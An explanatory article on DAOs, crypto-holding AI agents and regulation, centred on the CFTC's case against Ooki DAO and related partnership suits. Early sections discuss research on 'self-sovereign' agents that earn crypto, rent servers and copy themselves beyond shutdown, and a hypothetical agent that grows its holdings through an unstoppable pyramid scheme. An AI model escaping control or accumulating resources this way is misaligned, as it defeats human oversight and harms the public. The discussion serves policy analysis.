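# Decentralized Autonomous Organizations, Crypto-Funded AI Agents and the Reach of Regulation

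## Crypto wallets, DAOs, AI agents and the question of regulatory reach

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps a common fund on a blockchain and spends it by vote, using programs for much of the work that officers and a bank do for an ordinary association. A crypto-holding agent is an AI system that can send payments from a cryptocurrency wallet. DAOs have existed for about a decade, while agents with wallets became common only in the mid-2020s. Both pose a problem for financial law because licences, capital requirements and seizure orders usually take effect through an identifiable person, firm or intermediary, and DAOs and agents can, at least in principle, move money without one. US lawmakers took up the issue of agents in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026), a report in the payments trade press,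 finance still depends on knowing who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money.

### Keys, wallets and blockchains

A bank balance is an entry in the bank's books, and a customer makes a payment by instructing the bank to lower one balance and raise another. Cryptocurrency replaces the bank's books with a blockchain, a shared transaction record that many computers keep and that no single party can normally alter. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the best-known examples, are permissionless, which means that any person or program can use them and any computer can help keep the record, without registration or approval. Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets*, explain that the record stays consistent without a manager because the operators who add new batches of transactions earn rewards and fees, and each does best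 by following the common rules as long as the others do.

A person can hold cryptocurrency without opening an account. The user's software picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes from it a public key and then an address, a shorter string of characters to which others can send funds. Reversing this computation is practically impossible, so publishing the address does not reveal the private key. To spend coins, the software writes a short message with the amount and the recipient's address and signs it with the private key. The signature is a number computed from the message and the private key, and anyone can check it using the public key. The network's computers check the signature, confirm that the address has the coins, and add the transfer to the record. None of these steps requires a name, and a person or a program can create a thousand addresses in an afternoon.

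Whoever has the private key controls the funds. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, observes that transfers are hard to reverse and lists keys and signing procedures among the most valuable targets for thieves. In February 2025, North Korean attackers took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by deceiving people and compromising its suppliers. Mistaken transfers are also hard to reverse. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe how an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

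A wallet is software or hardware that keeps private keys and signs payments. The coins themselves exist only as entries on the blockchain. With a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the keys for the user and can refuse to sign, so a regulator who wants to stop a payment can contact the company. With a non-custodial wallet, the user keeps the keys, and the regulator can contact only the user, whose identity may be unknown.

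### Contracts that pay and a DAO that votes

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out according to rules in its code. Its author publishes it in a transaction, it receives an address, and others can then trigger it by sending a transaction to that address. A simple one might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller once a courier's data feed shows that the parcel has arrived. Some authors keep the power to amend their contracts. If nobody has that power, the contract is immutable, and Marino and Juels point out that even its creator cannot change the code. Trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts are called decentralized finance, or DeFi.

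Bitcoin's price swings make it awkward for paying bills. Stablecoins are tokens meant to avoid this problem by tracking the value of a currency such as the dollar. Unlike Bitcoin, they usually have an issuer, a company that creates a token when a customer hands over a dollar and destroys the token when it pays the dollar back. Aldasoro and colleagues note that this central position also lets the issuer freeze the tokens in a given wallet or refuse to exchange them. So a person who holds dollar stablecoins in a non-custodial wallet, with sole control of the key, may still be unable to move them.

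A DAO combines these parts. Suppose one maintains a piece of free software. Its treasury is a smart contract holding 50,000 dollar-pegged stablecoins, and it has issued 1,000 tradable governance tokens, each worth one vote. Ana, who owns 40 of them, proposes paying a designer 2,000 stablecoins for a new website by sending the contract a transaction with the amount and the designer's address. Over the following week, the other holders vote by signing with the keys to their own wallets. Holders of 310 tokens vote yes, holders of 120 vote no, and the rest don't vote. The contract requires a majority of the votes cast and a turnout of at least 300 tokens. Both conditions are met, so at the end of the week the contract sends the 2,000 stablecoins to the designer's address. No treasurer has to sign the payment, and the other members don't need to know Ana's full name.

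Real DAOs seldom work exactly like the example. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between the two technologies, describes token-weighted voting as plutocratic because wealthier people can buy more voting power. In the example, one person with 310 tokens could have passed the payment alone. Turnout is often low, and many holders delegate their votes. DAOs commonly vote on Snapshot, a free service that runs off the blockchain, and use a contract only for the payment. Many treasuries are held in wallets that require signatures from several trusted people, and many DAOs also have a security council that can overturn a vote. The US derivatives regulator's lawsuit against Ooki DAO raised the practical question of how much of this system members control and whether they are responsible for it.

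### AI agents that can pay

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions. Most agents now in use consist of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, scripts and other companies' software. The user states a goal in ordinary words. The model then selects a tool and supplies its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. A developer can make a crypto wallet one of the tools. A payment is then another step in the cycle, in which the model outputs an address and an amount, and the wallet software signs the transfer and sends it to the network.

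An agent can use a crypto wallet to pay without a bank account. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent has great trouble getting access to ordinary banking because it has no identity as a natural person, whereas control of a crypto wallet depends only on possession of the key. New payment standards shorten the process further. The designers of the web reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but small payments never caught on because, as Allen and colleagues explain, people found it tiresome to decide repeatedly whether a page was worth a few cents. An agent can make those decisions for its user by applying a spending policy that the user sets once. Under x402, a standard named after the code, a website can answer an agent's request with a price, receive a small stablecoin payment and deliver the page.

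*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) finds that most agent activity takes place on Ethereum and the networks attached to it, and that agents pay mainly in stablecoins, above all USDC, because they need predictable prices. Wu also cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which put 9,000 open-ended monetary decisions to 36 language models without suggesting any currency. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time. This difference matters for regulation because a stablecoin issuer can freeze the money an agent spends, but bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze its savings.

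*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, strictly defines an "autonomous financial agent". Such an agent runs on one or more language models, keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes a trading assistant that waits for a person to click "confirm", a bot that follows fixed rules, and a chatbot that only gives advice. The term "crypto-holding agent" is looser about control and covers any AI agent that can send payments from a crypto wallet, whoever ultimately controls the keys.

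Even an agent that passes the strict test may be easy to switch off. Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is a system's ability to act on what it perceives and learns, while execution autonomy is a running program's resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract can have a great deal of execution autonomy with no intelligence. Today's agents tend to have intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, because an administrator can turn off the server. A wallet provides neither kind, but it lets an agent trade and pay without a person's approval each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation.

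### How financial rules take hold

Financial regulation normally depends on an identifiable person or company that can apply for a licence, put up capital and lose the licence. Licensing rules require a business to register or win approval before it offers a service. Capital rules require a regulated firm to hold a minimum amount of its own funds against its risks, so that its owners bear losses before its customers do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), usually known as MiCA, applies both kinds of rule to crypto. A company that wants to offer the public a token backed by a basket of assets generally needs a registered office in the Union, permission from a national authority and funds of its own, and its managers and main shareholders must be of good repute.

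Regulation also relies heavily on banks and other intermediaries. Every bank payment goes through a firm that must by law check its customers and refuse some of them. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint because banks, or the governments that oversee them, can monitor transactions, halt them and freeze accounts. Since the bank holds the money, a court can also order the bank to hand it over without the account holder's cooperation.

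Regulators applied this model to crypto as far as they could. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, classed people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not those who merely use it. According to Allen and colleagues, regulation has since applied mainly where people convert between crypto and ordinary money. The points where they convert crypto into ordinary money, such as exchanges, are known as off-ramps.

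Between those points, there are few people to whom the model can apply. Aldasoro and colleagues write that no individual intermediary can answer for a transfer on a permissionless blockchain, and that conventional intervention cannot reach funds in non-custodial wallets. They acknowledge that stablecoin issuers have frozen balances in prominent criminal cases, but think it unrealistic to police billions of everyday transactions that way. Under Recital 22 of MiCA, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, the law covers persons and undertakings even when part of their service is decentralised, but not services that run in a fully decentralised manner "without any intermediary".

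### The argument in five premises

An agent with its own keys would seem to fit that gap. The worry that follows from this can be set out as an argument in which the last premise is also the conclusion:

1. Licensing rules and capital rules need an identifiable person or intermediary.
2. Software can hold and move crypto without either.
3. AI agents can attract or earn money.
4. That money buys computing power and services.
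5. So an AI agent can grow beyond the reach of those rules.

In the second premise, "software" has to mean software that alone holds its keys, because any person or company that also held them would be the one the law applies to. The third premise covers two sources of income. An agent attracts money when people send it gifts or bid up the tokens it holds, as they did with Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose promotion of a joke token lifted the value of its wallet above $1 million. It earns money when a customer pays for its work or when it trades at a profit.

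The fourth premise depends on sellers accepting crypto. Qu and colleagues point to services that already take it for access to language models, and to a smaller, newer group of cloud companies that take it for servers. They argue that an agent whose income covers its running costs no longer needs a sponsor, and that one with a surplus can rent more servers and start copies of itself. Once new copies start faster than anyone can take old ones down, closing a single server achieves little. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can do all this and also adapt its methods as conditions change. They present such an agent as a near-term possibility and acknowledge that no complete example existed when they wrote in April 2026.

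The conclusion also requires a single agent to satisfy all the premises at once, with the same money. The agent must have earned the funds, be the only one able to move them, and find a seller of computing power who will accept them. The rules in question are licensing and capital rules, and an agent might escape both and still lose its funds to a freeze or its server to a court order.

Researchers who study AI risk have long worried about agents with open-ended goals, such as "maximize revenue" or "keep running", which can never be completed. Money helps with nearly any goal, so an agent may accumulate it even when its assigned task is harmless, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent then launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract that nobody can dismantle.

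Opinions differ on whether the law can limit this. Wu holds that existing regulation can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but considers the question unresolved when an anonymous developer's agent runs on decentralized infrastructure. Qu and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that deterrence through liability assumes an owner who remains identifiable and accountable, whereas an agent that pays its own costs may outlast its owner's interest or control. Regulation would then reduce the number of law-abiding deployments without preventing the anonymous ones. They would prefer governments to act on an agent's surroundings, for instance by watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power or by requiring proof that a human is present. They also favour legal obligations that attach directly to an agent's funds, with a power to freeze or seize them. For this,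 someone would need a way to reach the funds without the agent's key.

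## The CFTC case against Ooki DAO

On 22 September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, sued Ooki DAO, an organization with no address, officers or list of members. The DAO controlled software that let anyone make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, and the CFTC accused it of running a trading business without a licence. The founders had handed the software to the DAO because they believed regulators would then have nobody to pursue. The case tested whether a licensing rule still works after owners give their business to its users. The CFTC won by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared for the DAO.

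### A trading platform made of smart contracts

The software began as the bZx Protocol, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, residents of the state of Georgia, ran it from June 2019 through their company, bZeroX. The main example in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) is a trader who expects ether, Ethereum's own currency, to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. On bZx, the trader could open a position that magnified the price change five times.

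Suppose a trader sends a bZx contract $1,000 of ether as collateral. The contract borrows $4,000 of DAI from a pool funded by other users, exchanges it for ether on a separate trading service, and locks up the ether it receives. The trader now has a $5,000 position in ether and gets a token that represents it. If ether rises by 10%, the trader can redeem the token for a profit of $500, before fees. If ether falls by 10%, the contract keeps $500 of the collateral to cover the loss. After a steeper fall, the protocol automatically sells the position so the pool can recover its DAI before the collateral runs out.

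Users who funded the pool earned interest and received governance tokens called BZRX. bZeroX charged fees for opening loans and for trading, and took a share of the lenders' interest. By its own account, it had collected about $550,000 by August 2021. On its website, it promised traders that there was "no need for any verification, KYC or AML", where KYC and AML stand for know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering checks.

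The contracts handled each trade automatically, but bZeroX held administrator keys that let it rewrite the code, pause trading, block withdrawals and move the funds inside the contracts. In February 2020, one or more anonymous traders allegedly manipulated prices the protocol relied on, and users lost money. bZeroX used its keys to pause trading and repair the code, but it could not identify the traders because it had never asked its customers who they were.

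This business fell under the CFTC's rules because it offered leverage. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on derivatives, treats many digital assets as commodities. With some exceptions, a business may offer leveraged commodity trades to retail customers only on a CFTC-approved exchange. Most people count as retail customers, because the statute generally exempts only individuals with more than $10 million invested, or $5 million if they are hedging a risk. Trades that end in actual delivery within 28 days are also exempt, but bZx positions rolled over every 28 days.

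The firm that deals with the customer needs a separate licence, as a futures commission merchant. This is a person or organization that solicits or accepts orders for such trades and takes money or property to secure them. It must register, keep customers' assets apart from its own, meet capital requirements and verify its customers' identities. The CFTC has had much less power over spot trading, in which people buy crypto outright. According to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*, the agency is now using a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, to claim some authority there after Congress failed to advance the Clarity Act, a bill on crypto markets.

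### Giving the keys to the community

On 23 August 2021, bZeroX transferred the protocol and its administrator keys to the bZx DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO that December. Kistner had explained why on an earlier public call. He said that many people in the industry were receiving legal notices and that lawmakers were deciding whether DeFi companies should have to register. When regulators asked bZx to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC quoted him at the start of its complaint as evidence that the founders wanted the DAO to be "enforcement-proof".

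Users could still open the same positions through the same kind of website, and they paid the same kinds of fees, which now went into the DAO's treasury. Proposals began on an online forum. Those with some support could go to a non-binding "snapshot" poll and then to a binding vote through a smart contract. People authorized by the DAO then carried out the result. In September 2021 token holders approved a budget that Bean and Kistner had proposed for marketing, development and legal expenses. Two months later a thief tricked one of the developers into giving up access and stole assets from the protocol, and the holders voted to compensate some of those who had lost money.

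This record helped the CFTC a good deal, because a group of people could still change or stop the protocol, collected revenue from it and voted on how to spend the money. If Bean and Kistner had destroyed the administrator keys and walked away, the CFTC would have had difficulty identifying anyone who was running the protocol.

### The settlement and the definition of a member

The CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, on the same day that it sued Ooki DAO in federal court in California. The three settling parties agreed to a $250,000 penalty, for which each was liable in full. The settlement also required the founders to leave the DAO's governance, stop voting their tokens and cooperate with any CFTC lawsuit against the DAO. They neither admitted nor denied the agency's findings.

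The CFTC had a conventional legal basis for holding Bean and Kistner liable for violations before the handover. They had controlled a company that broke the rules, and the statute makes such people liable if they knowingly induced the violations or failed to act in good faith. The CFTC needed another reason to hold them responsible for what the DAO did after the handover. It explained its reasoning in its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, which records the settlement.

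The CFTC argued that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, which federal courts define as a voluntary group of people, without a charter, who have come together by mutual consent to promote a common objective. Sports clubs and campaign groups often qualify. The CFTC argued that Ooki DAO's token holders had the common objective of governing the protocol, and that the association was for-profit because it charged fees and had distributed revenue to its members. Under partnership law, the members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts.

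The DAO had no membership list, so the CFTC had to define who its members were. It said that anyone who voted Ooki tokens to affect the outcome of a governance vote had voluntarily become a member. Bean and Kistner had voted, so in the CFTC's view they were personally liable for the DAO's violations.

Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's commissioners, voted against both actions because of this step. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* (2022), she agreed that the protocol was operating illegally and that a DAO is not exempt from the law. She objected to making people liable for how they had voted, or for having voted at all. She imagined a DAO that holds a single vote on a matter unrelated to compliance, in which token holder A votes and token holder B does not. Under the CFTC's definition, A is now personally exposed, perhaps unknowingly,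 to penalties for anything illegal the DAO does, while B is safe. The same would happen if A had voted to make the DAO obey the law. Mersinger concluded that the sensible course for any holder would be never to vote.

Mersinger also argued that the CFTC had no legal authority for the theory. The Commodity Exchange Act provides three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation: the violator acted as that person's agent, the person controlled the violator, or the person knowingly helped. None of these depends on membership alone. The CFTC had instead relied on two contract disputes and a case about a broken leg, all between private parties under state law. Mersinger thought there was a large step from collecting an association's unpaid bills to imposing government penalties on its members. *CFTC Warns DeFi Traders*, a client note from the law firm Katten, likewise observed that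 the agency had cited nothing in its own statute or regulations for this extension.

Mersinger would have charged the founders, Bean and Kistner, with aiding and abetting. They had set up the DAO to run a protocol they knew well, announced that the new structure would put it out of regulators' reach, and continued to promote it. That charge would have produced the same result for them, but it would not have reached ordinary voters, who had done none of these things. She wanted the CFTC to decide whether voters were liable through a public rulemaking, with notice and comment, before it punished anyone on the basis of their votes. Her objection went unanswered because Bean and Kistner, the two people with a reason to raise it in court, settled.

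### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

A US lawsuit can't proceed until the plaintiff has formally delivered, or "served", the complaint on the defendant. The CFTC could find neither a physical address for Ooki DAO nor a person authorized to accept documents on its behalf. So it submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted a notice on the online forum, and asked the court to accept this as service. Judge William Orrick agreed in October, according to The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022).

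Four outside groups then asked to participate as friends of the court, who can submit arguments without becoming parties to the case. They were the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy organization; LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his decision. The groups argued in part that the CFTC should have served individual token holders, whom it could evidently find, since it had just settled with two people connected to the DAO.

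At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC's lawyers mentioned that Bean and Kistner were token holders. Orrick wrote in the *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that this was new to him and that neither the complaint nor the request for online service had mentioned it. He told the CFTC to serve both men. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them only as individuals and confirmed that neither could vote in the DAO any longer.

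Orrick gave his full reasons on 20 December in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). California's procedure for serving an association that has not appointed anyone to receive documents includes mailing a copy to its last known address, but Ooki DAO had never had an address. Orrick therefore used a fallback rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". He compared the case to a 2002 appeals court decision about an online business that had made itself reachable only by email. The appeals court had allowed service by email because the business itself preferred to be contacted that way. Similarly, Ooki DAO had offered the public a chat box and a forum.

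There was also good evidence that the DAO knew about the lawsuit. The posts set off a long discussion on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account commented on the lawsuit, and token holders held a snapshot vote on how to respond. The ruling depends on these facts, and a DAO with no website or forum, or whose members ignored theirs, would present a harder problem.

### Whether the DAO was a group or a technology

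The friends of the court argued, more fundamentally, that a DAO is a tool that people use, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick rejected this, "at least in this specific case", because of the administrator keys. While bZeroX had the keys, the CFTC could have sued it for how it used them. Now that the token holders controlled the keys by vote, the CFTC could sue them as a group for how they used them.

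He then applied California's definition of an unincorporated association, which requires two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The group must also use a common name in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognize the group. Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund disputed mutual consent, since different people had cast different votes at different times. Orrick answered that mutual consent means consent to join. He reasoned that holders who did not want a say in governance could sell their tokens, and that someone who votes against a proposal that passes has still agreed to take part in governing.

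Andreessen Horowitz argued that the DAO, as the CFTC described it, lacked a lawful purpose. California courts have held that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because their common purpose is criminal, and the CFTC was accusing the DAO of existing to run an illegal exchange. Orrick thought the comparison far-fetched, because running a leveraged trading platform is legal for those who follow the rules, and the DAO's purpose was to govern one. On fairness, he wrote that the complaint described an unregistered protocol operating in breach of federal law, and that "someone must be responsible".

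The CFTC counted only token holders who had voted as members of the DAO, but Orrick went further. He wrote that, judging by the complaint, holders who had not voted also seemed to be members, because the point of holding a token was to be able to vote. On that view, Mersinger's token holder B is also a member. This would remove the incentive to avoid voting, but it would also make many more people members of an organization that the government is suing.

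The definition also requires an association to have at least two persons, and Orrick could find them because people held the tokens. The same reasoning would not make a lone program with its own wallet a defendant, so a regulator would need another way to find the people behind it.

All of this decided only whether the CFTC could sue the DAO and had served it properly. Orrick wrote that whether the Commodity Exchange Act applied to the DAO was a question for a later stage, when both sides could argue it. The friends of the court warned that this stage would never come, because the CFTC had designed the lawsuit so that no defendant would appear. Orrick was unconvinced because the DAO knew about the case, so staying away would be a strategic decision.

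### The default judgment

The DAO missed the deadline to respond, and in January 2023 the CFTC asked the court to rule without it, as CoinDesk (2023) reported. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Anyone who defended the DAO in court would be identifying themselves as a member, and might then be personally liable for what it had done. The CFTC's theory of membership therefore made it risky for members to challenge that theory. Bean and Kistner had already been identified, but their settlement barred them from the DAO's activities and from publicly denying the agency's findings.

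On 8 June 2023, Orrick issued the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). He first considered whether the court had jurisdiction over the DAO and found that it did, because the DAO had sufficient dealings with the United States as a whole. The protocol was open to American users, some token holders had voted from within the country, and the founders had promoted the protocol or worked for it while there.

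He then reached the question he had postponed. The Commodity Exchange Act makes "any person" liable for violations and defines the word to include associations. The statute does not say what an association is. Orrick held that Ooki DAO met both the California definition and the federal one, for the reasons he had given in December, and was therefore a "person" that the CFTC could hold liable. He found three violations:

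- The DAO had offered leveraged retail commodity trades outside a registered exchange.
- It had acted as a futures commission merchant without registering.
- It had failed to set up the customer identification and anti-money-laundering procedures that a futures commission merchant must have.

The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, or $643,542 for all three. (*Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, a note by the law firm Kramer Levin, transposes two digits and gives $634,542.) The sum was modest for a case of this kind, but it was more than the total fees bZeroX reported collecting in its two years in charge.

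The *Judgment* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also permanently banned the DAO from trading futures and similar contracts, for itself or for others, and from registering with the CFTC. The registration ban means that Ooki DAO cannot cure the original offence by applying for a licence now. The court ordered the DAO to take down every web page that offered leveraged trading to Americans, including those at ooki.com. It gave a similar order to any company in the United States that provided web hosting or domain names for those pages and received notice of the judgment. These companies also had to preserve documents and tell the CFTC about other sites that the DAO controlled.

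The friends of the court had opposed the order to remove the website, which the complaint had not specifically requested. A default judgment may not grant a kind of relief the complaint did not request, because a defendant deciding whether to respond needs to know what it could lose. Orrick decided that the complaint had given enough warning, since it sought an order stopping the violations and described the website as the public's means of access to the protocol. He added that taking the site down "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

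### How much the ruling settled

Ian McGinley, then the CFTC's enforcement director, called the decision "precedent-setting" and a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to escape the law by forming a DAO. He also said in his statement that the court had held that Ooki DAO violated the law as charged (CFTC, 2023), but this gives the ruling too much weight, since it was a default judgment.

When a defendant fails to respond, a US court accepts the complaint's properly stated factual allegations about liability as true and decides only whether they amount to a violation. The District Court followed this rule, and Judge Orrick expressly declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" that the CFTC had drafted for him. Nobody had questioned witnesses or produced opposing evidence to test the agency's account of how the DAO worked.

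The gap is clearest on the question of control. The friends of the court argued that the token holders' voting rights did not amount to operating a trading platform. Orrick replied that he had already decided otherwise in December. But that ruling decided only whether the CFTC could sue the DAO, and it relied on the complaint's description of the administrator keys. Both rulings therefore accepted the agency's version of a central fact without requiring anyone to prove it. That version may well have been accurate, given the votes on record, but a later DAO with a different arrangement of keys could still argue that no court has examined the point.

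A defendant might also have contested the charge of acting as a futures commission merchant. The definition requires both soliciting or accepting orders and taking money or property to secure the trades. Orrick's analysis covered the DAO's advertising and its failure to register, but not whether the DAO had taken anyone's money. Users had sent their collateral to smart contracts, and the protocol's selling point was that no intermediary took custody of it. The CFTC had a reasonable answer, since the holders' keys could move the funds in those contracts. The question affects most of DeFi. The third violation also depends on it, because only a futures commission merchant had to have the identification procedures.

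Small errors can also go uncorrected when there is no opponent. Orrick wrote that the founders had "admitted" to operating the platform unlawfully. In the settlement, they had neither admitted nor denied this, though they agreed that the CFTC could treat its findings as true in other proceedings it brought.

A federal district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even if it was fully argued. They follow it if they find the reasoning persuasive, and a ruling that rests on untested allegations is less persuasive. The friends of the court could not replace a defendant, because they could not present evidence as a party would or appeal the result. The legal definition is the most persuasive part of the ruling, since it was a question of law on which capable lawyers had argued both sides. A court facing another DAO whose holders vote, collect fees and control the software would probably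 start from Orrick's view that such a group is an association. The ruling would offer much less guidance if the contracts were immutable or the votes decided nothing important.

### What the order could reach

The CFTC's two actions had the most effect on people and companies in the United States whom the agency could identify and locate. Bean and Kistner accepted a penalty and agreed to withdraw from the DAO in a settlement announced on the day of the lawsuit. The hosting and domain companies had broken no law, but the judgment could compel them to remove the site whether or not the DAO cooperated, much as ordinary payments can be blocked through banks.

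By 2022, copies of the protocol's smart contracts were running on Ethereum and two other blockchains. A website makes such contracts convenient to use by preparing the transactions that a user's wallet then signs. But a user who knows a contract's address can send it the same transactions directly, and anyone else can build a website that does the same job. The judgment applied only to pages that the DAO or people acting for it had posted or authorized, and only to service providers in the United States. It gave no orders to the operators of the computers that maintain the blockchains.

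The token holders could have gone further by voting to pause trading with the administrator keys, which would have shut the business down inside the contracts themselves. The injunction required the DAO to stop offering trading, but the court could not cast those votes and had not identified any remaining holder it could punish for not voting. The founders knew the system best, but the CFTC had made them give up their votes nine months earlier.

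Collecting the penalty raised the same difficulty, because the token holders would have had to vote to send the CFTC $643,542 from the DAO's treasury. The judgment did not order anyone else to freeze the treasury or hand it over. It is unclear whether the DAO ever paid or what happened to the protocol afterwards.

The CFTC might have tried to collect from individual members instead, since it had said in the settlement that they were liable for the DAO's debts. But it had sued only the organization, and Orrick wrote in his December order that it was not clear the agency could make holders individually pay what the treasury owed. The judgment named only Ooki DAO and left the anonymous holders' liability undecided, though people who had lost money on bZx were already pursuing that question in a private lawsuit.

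## Who can be made to answer for a DAO

The users who lost money on bZx wanted a judgment they could collect, so they relied on partnership law, which any injured person can invoke without waiting for a regulator. Under that law, people who run a business together without forming a company may each owe all of its debts. Three federal judges in California have let such claims against DAOs go ahead, but none has yet decided, after hearing evidence, that a token holder must pay.

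### Becoming a partner by accident

In California, as in most US states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to and haven't signed or filed anything. Two friends who buy a van and split what they earn from moving furniture are partners, even if they have agreed not to call themselves that. They can avoid this by forming a company to own the business.

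General partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole of a partnership debt from any one of them. If the friends' business owes $90,000 and one friend has no money, the creditor can collect the full $90,000 from the other. The friend who pays then has a right of contribution, which is a claim against the first for a fair share, but can recover only what the first is able to pay. However, a creditor must generally exhaust the partnership's property before taking a partner's, and new partners aren't personally liable for debts that arose before they joined.

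Courts decide whether a partnership exists by looking at whether people had a right to help manage the business, shared its profits and losses, and contributed money, property or work. A shareholder in an ordinary company may do all of these things without becoming personally liable, because the company owns the business and owes its debts. A DAO's token holders often have similar rights without a company to own the business and owe its debts.

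### Sarcuni v. bZx DAO

The case arose from the theft of about $55 million from bZx in November 2021. The thief used software hidden in an emailed Word document to get into a developer's wallet, which contained the private key to users' funds on two of the protocol's three blockchains. Nineteen users, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued for negligence in May 2022. They argued that the DAO should never have let one person's computer expose everyone's money. They also said the DAO's compensation plan would take thousands of years to repay them.

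The users sued bZx DAO and its successor, Ooki DAO. They also sued the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, two of the founders' companies, and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, as partners in the DAO. The founders' side replied that token holders voted on only a narrow set of matters and had never agreed to share losses. They said that treating every holder as a partner with unlimited liability would radically expand partnership law.

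In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California rejected these arguments. He reasoned that limited voting rights were enough because a partner may control only part of a business. Token holders could vote to pay themselves from the treasury, much as a company pays dividends, and an agreement to share profits normally implies one to share losses. He answered the objection about radical expansion by noting that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability. Burns quoted Kistner's remark about giving everything to the community, as the CFTC had.

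Burns then treated anyone who held a BZRX token as a partner. Leveragebox, one of the founders' companies, had allegedly operated the trading platform at the time of the theft, but he dismissed the claim against it because the users had not alleged that it held tokens, managed the DAO or shared its profits. The two investors stayed in the case because they had allegedly taken part in decisions, which only token holders could do. Burns also dismissed the claim against Bean, who had argued that the court lacked jurisdiction over him, but let the claim against Kistner proceed.

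Burns was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, as in a default judgment. The users still had to prove that the partnership existed, that it had been careless, and that each defendant belonged to it. No reported decision has since settled those points.

### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Lido is a far larger business than bZx was. Ethereum pays people called validators to check new transactions. Each must deposit at least 32 ether, which they can lose if they are dishonest. Lido pools smaller sums from many users and assigns them to validators. The users receive 90% of the rewards, and Lido and the validators receive 5% each. According to the complaint against it, Lido had more than $30 billion deposited this way, which would earn it about $50 million a year. Holders of its LDO token vote to choose the validators.

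Andrew Samuels, a Californian, bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued Lido that December, claiming that LDO was a security and that Lido had broken federal law by not registering it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of an unregistered security can recover their money from whoever sold it or solicited the purchase. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another on a remote Australian island territory, and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought LDO: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures.

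The DAO did not appear in court at first, and the judge allowed Samuels to notify it by other means, including a post on its forum. A forum proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, then asked token holders to appoint and fund a Delaware company called Dolphin to hire lawyers. The proposal denied that the DAO was a partnership or any other kind of legal entity. Dolphin told the court that Lido was only a set of Ethereum programs that anybody could copy, and that the holders' votes were merely polls.

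In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) was not persuaded that Lido was just software, and noted that the investment firms "do not have the audacity" to argue that it was. The DAO, as Samuels described it, made decisions by vote, kept its earnings in a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Samuels was suing the people who ran this copy of the software, so it did not matter that others could run their own.

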